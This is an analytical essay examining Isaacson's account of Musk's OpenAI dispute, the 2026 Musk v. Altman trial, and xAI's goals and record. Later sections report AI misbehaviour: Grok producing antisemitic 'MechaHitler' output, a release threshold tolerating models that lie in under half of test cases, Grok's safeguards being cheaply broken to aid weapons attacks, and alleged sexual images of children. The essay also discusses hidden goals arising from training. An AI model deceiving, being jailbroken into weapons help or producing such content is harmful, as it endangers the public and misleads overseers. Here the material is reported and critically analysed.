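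On September 20 Sutskever and Brockman wrote to Musk and Altman with the subject line "Honest Thoughts." They told Musk that his structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI." They wrote that they shared his fear that Hassabis could create an AGI dictatorship, so it was a bad idea to set up a company in which Musk could become a dictator himself. This was Musk's own argument for founding OpenAI, and he doesn't seem to have had an answer to it. They were wary of Altman too, and told him they didn't understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him. Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough. He would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to staying, because otherwise he was a fool "providing free funding for you to create a startup." Altman wrote the next morning that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit.

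Some of the best evidence for Musk's side comes from the following weeks. On September 22 Zilis told him that Brockman and Sutskever wanted to continue with the nonprofit and knew they would have to guarantee that they wouldn't go off and do something else. In November, however, Brockman wrote in his private journal that they wanted Musk out, that "it'd be wrong to steal the non-profit from him," and that Musk could correctly say they hadn't been honest about still wanting a for-profit without him. OpenAI replies that Brockman was considering whether to accept Musk's terms for staying a nonprofit, and that he and Sutskever never accepted them because converting later would have been deceptive. This explains some of the entries well. But the company also concedes that the founders privately considered removing Musk from the board, and in January 2018 Brockman was still writing to him that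 they must try their best to remain a nonprofit.

Isaacson's TIME adaptation leaves out the for-profit talks, Musk's demands for a majority stake and the top job, and the amount he donated.

### The break in 2018

Isaacson begins his account of the break with Musk's attempt to convince Altman to fold OpenAI into Tesla. He writes that the team refused, and that Altman then took over and started a for-profit arm. The emails confirm that Musk favored joining OpenAI to Tesla. Karpathy had suggested to him that OpenAI attach itself to Tesla and use it as a "cash cow." OpenAI's researchers would help Tesla finish its self-driving software within two or three years, and the extra car sales would pay for research on AGI. Musk forwarded this to Sutskever and Brockman on February 1, 2018, adding that Tesla was the only path with any hope of rivaling Google, though the chance was small.

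Metz and colleagues give a harsher account in the New York Times, citing four people familiar with the matter. According to these sources, Musk planned in late 2017 to wrest control of OpenAI from the other founders, turn it into a commercial operation and join it to Tesla. The Times published this in December 2023, three months after Isaacson's book came out and before any of the emails were public, so a reporter could have learned of the plan through interviews.

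Isaacson's short account of the break is misleading, though nothing in it is clearly false. Musk and the others had agreed on a for-profit company in 2017 but fell out over who would control it. Isaacson first mentions the for-profit arm after Musk has left, so a reader would take it for Altman's idea.

Musk left the board in February 2018. According to Rivlin, Altman made a panicky call to Reid Hoffman that year to say that "Elon's not happy." Hoffman later helped lead the first round of investment in OpenAI's for-profit arm. Musk knew about the arm early, because Zilis told him in the spring of 2018 that Altman planned to sell equity with a fixed maximum return. That December, Musk gave OpenAI a zero percent chance of mattering without dramatic changes and said it needed "billions per year immediately or forget it." In March 2019, Altman sent him an advance copy of the arm's announcement.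 The first investors could earn up to 100 times their money, and the nonprofit would own everything beyond that. Musk asked only that Altman make clear that Musk had no financial interest in the arm. Microsoft invested $1 billion that year.

### The meeting of February 2023

Musk was complaining about the for-profit arm months before the meeting Isaacson describes. In October 2022, shortly before he took over Twitter, he texted Altman that OpenAI's $20 billion valuation disturbed him. He wrote that he had provided nearly all the early money and that this was "a bait and switch." He was exaggerating his share, though perhaps not by much for the first two years. In November 2017, according to Brockman's notes, he had complained of supplying 70 percent of the cash. *OpenAI reveals emails showing Elon Musk backed its plans* (Metz and Ghaffary, 2024) gives OpenAI's own totals of less than $45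 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors.

In February 2023, Isaacson writes, Musk summoned Altman to Twitter and told him to bring OpenAI's founding documents. He challenged Altman to explain how a nonprofit funded by donations could legally become a for-profit that might make millions. Altman tried to show that the change was legitimate, said he owned no shares himself, and offered some to Musk, who declined. Isaacson doesn't name a source for the scene, but he describes Altman's feelings as well as his arguments, so Altman may have been a source.

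The October texts make the scene more believable and less dramatic. In them, Altman told Musk that OpenAI needed so much capital that it had no alternative, that he himself had no equity, and that Musk could still have the shares he had turned down when the for-profit arm was set up. Musk had therefore heard much of Altman's defense before he demanded it in person. His question was still fair, since his agreement in 2017 to a for-profit company under his own control doesn't make a different one under Altman lawful. But Isaacson shows only a donor asking what happened to his charity.

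A few weeks later, on the patio in Austin, Isaacson was with Zilis, who had witnessed the 2017 talks. She had carried messages between Musk and OpenAI throughout them and had afterward joined OpenAI's board. The TIME adaptation calls her Musk's "intellectual companion" on AI but mentions neither role.

After the meeting Musk attacked OpenAI in public. Isaacson writes that Altman felt Musk hadn't gone deeply enough into AI safety but was sincerely concerned about it. Altman also said Musk had been a "talent magnet" for OpenAI in its early days (Mollman, 2023, *Elon Musk is a 'jerk' but was a 'talent magnet' for OpenAI*). By 2026 he had changed his mind, testifying that Musk "didn't really care about the things I thought he cared about" and blaming the attacks on jealousy (AP, 2026). Altman had reasons to be conciliatory in 2023 and hostile in court, so Musk's private emails are better evidence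 than either statement. In February 2016 Musk told Brockman that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress." His fear seems real, though it's hard to tell how much of it was about AI and how much was about Hassabis and Google having it.

### Musk v. Altman

Musk sued OpenAI in 2024. From early on, his case mixed the charity's interests with his own. In a filing quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*, he accused OpenAI and Microsoft of exploiting his donations to build a monopoly "now specifically targeting xAI," his own company. The trial began in Oakland in late April 2026 and lasted three weeks. He wanted any damages to go to OpenAI's charitable arm rather than to himself, and he wanted Altman removed from the board.

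On the stand, Musk said that the case was simple and that "it's not OK to steal a charity." The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Elon Musk takes stand in trial vs. Sam Altman* (2026) reports a subtler argument from his lawyer, Steven Molo. Molo accepted that the founders had settled on a for-profit arm, but said it was supposed to support the nonprofit and limit investors' earnings. He said the decisive betrayal was a deal that became known in 2022 and gave Microsoft control of much of OpenAI's intellectual property through licensing. Musk testified that he hadn't opposed a for-profit arm, but that "the tail shouldn't wag the dog," and that the arm was supposed to disappear once OpenAI had worked out AGI.

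The 2017 emails don't refute this version, because it can be true even if Musk didn't want a pure nonprofit. It does require that somebody promised him those limits. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, said there was no record of a promise to stay a nonprofit forever or to open-source everything. Musk's "Yup" to Sutskever is strong support for Savitt on open source. Savitt said Musk sued because he "didn't get his way with OpenAI." By Savitt's account, Musk had tried to take control of it and merge it with Tesla, and had stopped his quarterly donations of $5 million during the talks.

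Both sides could point to very large sums. Brockman revealed that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion, which helped Musk's claim that the founders had enriched themselves. OpenAI valued the nonprofit's stake at about $130 billion, which seemed at odds with the claim that the charity had been stolen. Witness testimony also helped both sides. Sutskever said that Musk's push for a controlling stake had "felt aggressive," but he also confirmed that he had written a memo in 2023 accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying." Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026), said the trial depended on whom the jurors believed.

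Neither Isaacson nor his biography seems to have been part of the evidence in the case. Isaacson did comment on it, telling the television program Squawk Box that Musk went into "demon mode" whenever he talked about feeling betrayed by Altman, according to Webull. Isaacson saw this himself, so his account is good evidence that Musk felt betrayed, but it doesn't show whether Altman betrayed him.

On May 18, after deliberating for less than two hours, all nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late, so they didn't have to decide whom to believe about the charity. Their verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed his claims. Musk had two or three years to sue, depending on the claim, and OpenAI argued that any harm to him had happened before 2021. Molo evidently failed to persuade the jury that this period began with the Microsoft deal of 2022. What Musk learned about the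 for-profit arm in 2018 and 2019 probably counted against him.

The verdict form covered only timing, according to The Decoder (2026), so the court never decided whether anyone had stolen a charity. Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The appeal may be difficult, Fortune (2026) reports, because the date by which he should have sued was a question of fact, and the judge said substantial evidence supported the jury's answer. The appeals court doesn't seem to have ruled by early December 2026.

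## The launch of xAI in 2023 and what became of its aims

Weeks after challenging Altman to justify OpenAI's for-profit arm, Musk texted Isaacson that he had important things to discuss that could "only be done in person." On the patio in Austin that March, he asked what anyone could do to make AI safe and to ensure "that human consciousness survives." According to Isaacson, Musk reasoned that the amount of human intelligence was leveling off because people weren't having enough children, while computer intelligence was growing exponentially and would one day dwarf it. AI systems were also learning to teach themselves, and might even upgrade their own code. Musk thought the singularity, the point at which AI races ahead on its own and leaves people behind, "could happen sooner than we expected."

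After a long silence, Musk said he couldn't "just sit around and do nothing," and wondered whether Twitter deserved so much of his time. He decided that getting to Mars was "now far more pressing" and that he also had to work on making AI safe, so he was starting an AI company.

The birth rate hardly matters to this argument, since exponential growth in computing would overtake human brainpower even if people had somewhat more children. Mars is a bigger problem for the argument because, as Hassabis had pointed out, superintelligent machines could follow the colonists there. A colony would help only against lesser dangers, such as a ruinous war fought with AI on Earth. Isaacson remarks that it was odd to discuss an apocalypse beside a swimming pool with two toddlers, but he doesn't raise the objection about Mars.

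Isaacson also gives less lofty motives. He writes that Musk resented being "left out of the fray" after founding and funding OpenAI, and worried about Microsoft and Google infecting their chatbots with what Musk called the woke-mind virus.

### Three goals and the data to reach them

Musk recruited Igor Babuschkin, a former DeepMind researcher, but told Isaacson that he would run xAI himself. Isaacson counts it as Musk's sixth company. In April Musk gave Babuschkin's team three goals: an assistant that would complete a programmer's code, a politically neutral chatbot to compete with OpenAI's GPT models, and an AGI that could reason and would pursue truth as its guiding principle. He wanted people to be able to give this AGI tasks like "Build a better rocket engine."

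Musk admitted that he was starting far behind OpenAI in chatbots. Isaacson argues that he could catch up, mostly because of the data his companies held. Chatbots learn from enormous collections of text, and Google and Microsoft had search engines, cloud services and email to draw on. Musk had Twitter, with more than a trillion posts and 500 million new ones a day, though he told Isaacson he had realized their value for AI only after buying the company. In July 2023 he temporarily limited how many posts a user could read each day, to stop Google and Microsoft from copying them in bulk. Tesla also received 160 billion frames of video a day from its cars. The video showed people getting around in the physical world, and robots might learn from it to do the same.

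Musk himself argued to Isaacson that if OpenAI had to build self-driving cars and Tesla had to build chatbots, Tesla would win.

Musk was at least right that engineers working for him could build a competitive chatbot. xAI released its first, Grok, in November 2023. By August 2026, the company claimed that Grok 4.6 was about as intelligent as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 (Hall, 2026, *SpaceXAI releases Grok 4.6*). But xAI built Grok with its own team, not Tesla's, and OpenAI never took up its half of the swap.

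There is less sign that the data made the difference. Deutscher (2026), in *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*, reports that the company credits Grok 4.7's performance to a new base model (the version produced by the first phase of training) and to longer practice on harder tasks. For coding, the company turned to the startup Cursor. Moon (2026), in *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help*, reports that Grok 4.5 was the first model it trained with Cursor. The company's $60 billion purchase of the startup closed in August. Part of that price presumably bought customers, but the company would have had less reason to pay it if it had already had all the data it needed to build a good coding assistant.

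### Would a truth-seeking AI keep humans around?

Musk told Isaacson that a "maximum truth-seeking AI" would care about understanding the universe and would probably preserve humanity as a result, "because we are an interesting part of the universe." According to Fortune (2023), he said at xAI's public launch in July 2023 that the safest kind of AI to build is one that is "maximally curious and truth-seeking." He preferred this to programming an AI with morality, because then "you have to ask whose morality."

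Scott Alexander's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), the fullest reply, appeared within days. Alexander liked the idea, since he found it creepy for a company to fix one culture's values in a machine forever, and he credited Musk for trying to avoid that. But he argued that the plan wouldn't work, and that the results would be terrible if it did.

An AI's interest in humans wouldn't protect them. Alexander points out that scientists find fruit flies interesting, but the flies seldom benefit. A curious AI might find human suffering as informative as human happiness, or let half of humanity flourish and keep the other half miserable as a control group. It might also finish studying happy humans and move on, as researchers who built colonies of contented rats to see what would happen later went back to less pleasant experiments. The AI wouldn't need eight billion people either, since it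 could dissect a few thousand and then run simulations. It would have no reason to prefer detailed simulations if crude ones took fewer resources.

Musk could answer that a good scientist doesn't destroy a unique specimen. An AI that can't predict what it will want to know about humans in a thousand years has a reason to keep them, since a simulation can't recover information that was left out of it. This is probably the best defense of his argument, but it only gives the AI a reason to keep some humans alive, not to let them run their own affairs.

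Musk's comparison is also too easy. Earth is "vastly more interesting than Mars," as he said, but a superintelligence could compare people with anything else it might make from the same matter and energy, not just with bare rock. Alexander suggests sentient lizard-people, or random noise, which by some formal definitions is more complex than a human being. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligence would kill everyone, similarly write that happy, free humans are an inefficient way to produce truths. They make this point in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

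All this assumes that somebody can build such an AI. Developers shape a model's behavior largely through reinforcement learning, which rewards some actions and penalizes others. Many different motives can produce the same rewarded actions. Alexander imagines an AI that explores Mayan ruins and the moons of Neptune, and so passes every test of curiosity. But its actual goal is to know the position of every atom in the solar system. Once it is powerful enough, it might empty the solar system, because then there would be nothing left that it didn't know. Alexander grants that every AI company faces this problem. The LessWrong post *maximal curiousity is not useful* adds that people mostly value truth because it helps them get other things they want. An AI could therefore be intensely curious in pursuit of almost any goal.

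Alexander would rather have an AI that follows orders. Musk could order it to be curious and tell it to stop if it began dissecting people, whereas he couldn't take back a built-in drive. But somebody has to give the orders, which is the danger Sutskever and Brockman had seen in Musk's plans for OpenAI. Alexander hopes that many people will have obedient AIs and keep one another in check, as OpenAI's founders had hoped in 2015.

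Musk also cited the "Waluigi effect" as an argument against teaching an AI morality. The idea, named after the villainous double of a Nintendo character, is that training a model to be good also teaches it exactly how to be bad, and a small push can flip it. Alexander saw little evidence for this. His main example was ChatGPT, which never started praising Hitler even though OpenAI had trained it hard against Nazism. He also noted that a curious AI could flip just as easily into one that prefers boring moon dust to people.

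Neither Musk nor xAI seems to have answered these objections directly. The company did have a serious safety adviser at the start, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, as the forum post *Some quotes & few personal opinions* notes. In a 2024 interview summarized on the anonymous fan site Muskwiki, Musk put more weight on honesty. He argued that nobody should train an AI to lie, because a system that accepts small lies may reason its way to catastrophic conclusions. This claim is more modest and more sensible. Honesty would make an AI easier to trust, but an honest AI could still want to get rid of people.

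### Grok's record

Musk's company reached the first of its three goals by buying Cursor, and renamed the product Grok Build on November 30, 2026, according to *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026).

xAI has done much worse at keeping Grok politically neutral. In May 2025 Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, and xAI blamed an unauthorized change to its instructions. That July, xAI told Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated. Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler" and making antisemitic accusations. Musk conceded that it had been "too eager to please and be manipulated." Yudkowsky and Soares add that Grok sometimes answered as if it were Musk, and that xAI had to tell it not to look up Musk's, xAI's or its own opinions on controversial subjects. Musk tried changing the instructions, then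 decided that the problem went deeper than the instructions and proposed retraining Grok on cleaned-up data.

The episode supports Musk on one point, since it showed that a small change can alter a chatbot's character. But it was mainly evidence for his critics' claim that developers can't yet choose a model's values. Musk had warned of a backlash against moral training, whereas xAI had loosened Grok's restrictions. Yudkowsky and Soares agree with Musk that rival companies train their chatbots to use evasive corporate language, and that this may bias the answers.

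xAI published a risk management framework in August 2025. For the danger of losing control of a model, it set a limit based on MASK, a test of whether a model will contradict its own beliefs under pressure. xAI would release a model only if it lied in fewer than half the cases. The test is meant to be hard, and other companies' models also lied often, but this is a strange standard for a company whose safety plan is truth-seeking. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #132 Part 2*, called the framework "no good very bad."

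FAR.AI, an AI safety research organization, also found weaknesses in Grok when it measured how much an attacker would have to spend to make four leading models help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it reports that the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300. According to Deutscher, SpaceX says that Grok 4.7, released two months later, set records on two tests of refusing dangerous requests in biology and cybersecurity.

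The Future of Life Institute gave xAI a D in its 2025 safety rankings. Seven experts graded nine companies for the summer 2026 edition, according to Krishan's *The "Safest" AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (2026). AFP's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026) reports that Anthropic came first but the industry as a whole failed on existential threats.

Two lawsuits concern warnings from inside xAI. Devin Kim, an engineer who left in September 2025 and now heads an AI safety think tank, sued in June 2026, alleging that xAI fired him for repeatedly raising concerns about Grok's safety and bias (Claims Journal, *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns*). Kim had feared that Grok might stoke discrimination and spread information about weapons of mass destruction, according to Dmytro Syzov's Ukrainian version of TechCrunch's report.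 New Mexico has sued Musk personally, along with xAI, X and SpaceX. The state alleges that Grok made sexual images of real children in the state and that the companies ignored warnings from staff, according to MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (2026). No court has yet ruled on the allegations in either case.

Babuschkin left in August 2025 to start an investment firm that would also support AI safety research. He said the firm was partly inspired by a dinner with Max Tegmark, who had written about the Napa Valley quarrel.

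xAI's goal of building a truth-seeking AGI is the hardest to judge. Grok 4.7 beat Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on tests of legal work and chip design, though OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did better still on chip design. Such tests measure what a model can do, and they could not show that it has the goal of understanding the universe. xAI itself merged with X, formerly Twitter, in 2025, and SpaceX bought the combined business in February 2026. By October, the company's *Terms of Service* (2026) used the name SpaceXSI, where "SI" presumably stands for superintelligence.

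### Warning about AI while building it

Musk registered xAI in Nevada on March 9, 2023. Later that month he signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Isaacson's TIME adaptation covers that month in detail but doesn't mention the letter, so it doesn't show Musk calling for a pause while he was setting up a competitor.

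Musk has a reasonable answer to the charge of hypocrisy. At the July launch, he said that he would pause advanced AI if he could, but that this didn't seem realistic. He said he had been "somewhat reluctant" to enter the field but wanted to influence the outcome rather than watch from the sidelines. Musk can consistently want everyone to slow down and still build AI as long as others don't slow down, just as a country can favor disarmament but refuse to disarm alone. If somebody is going to build superintelligence anyway, it may be better for one of the builders to be afraid of it.

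But Musk had already tried this with OpenAI, which was supposed to be the careful alternative to Google. By his own account, it became another danger, and he founded xAI to counter it. Each new competitor also gives the others a reason to hurry. In July 2026, Musk's company and OpenAI released competing models a day apart (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Elon Musk and Sam Altman are accusing each other of scamming investors*). Musk's justification works only if xAI is more careful than its rivals, and Grok's record offers little support for that.

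OpenAI's lawyers argued for a harsher reading at the trial, which Musk lost because he had sued too late. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* reports that he testified that the way to keep AI from "killing us all" was to keep it away from people trying to make money from it, and later acknowledged that xAI is a for-profit company. Over hours of questioning, Savitt suggested that Musk's fears grew whenever someone else was in charge. He also asked whether anyone but Musk had ever said that the 2015 meeting with Obama was about AI safety. When Savitt brought up OpenAI's "safety card," the document that describes a model's risks and safety tests, Musk asked why it would be a card, although xAI publishes the same kind of document and calls it a model card.

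Savitt's reading explains much of Musk's behavior, including his willingness to accept a for-profit OpenAI under his own control. It explains less well why he pledged money for safety research in January 2015, before he had his own lab to promote. He may well be sincerely afraid of AI and also believe that he should be the one to control it.

On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on the leading companies to slow down and leave more time between major advances to test new models. Musk replied, "Dario is right" (Brewster, 2026, *'Dario is right'*). Altman agreed too, and promised to give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees (Wheatley, 2026, *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). Musk's reply included no such promise and didn't say what he would do differently. Nine days later SpaceX released Grok 4.7, its most capable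 model so far. The release didn't contradict Musk's reply, because Amodei hadn't asked anyone to stop work and the company must have trained most of the model before his call.
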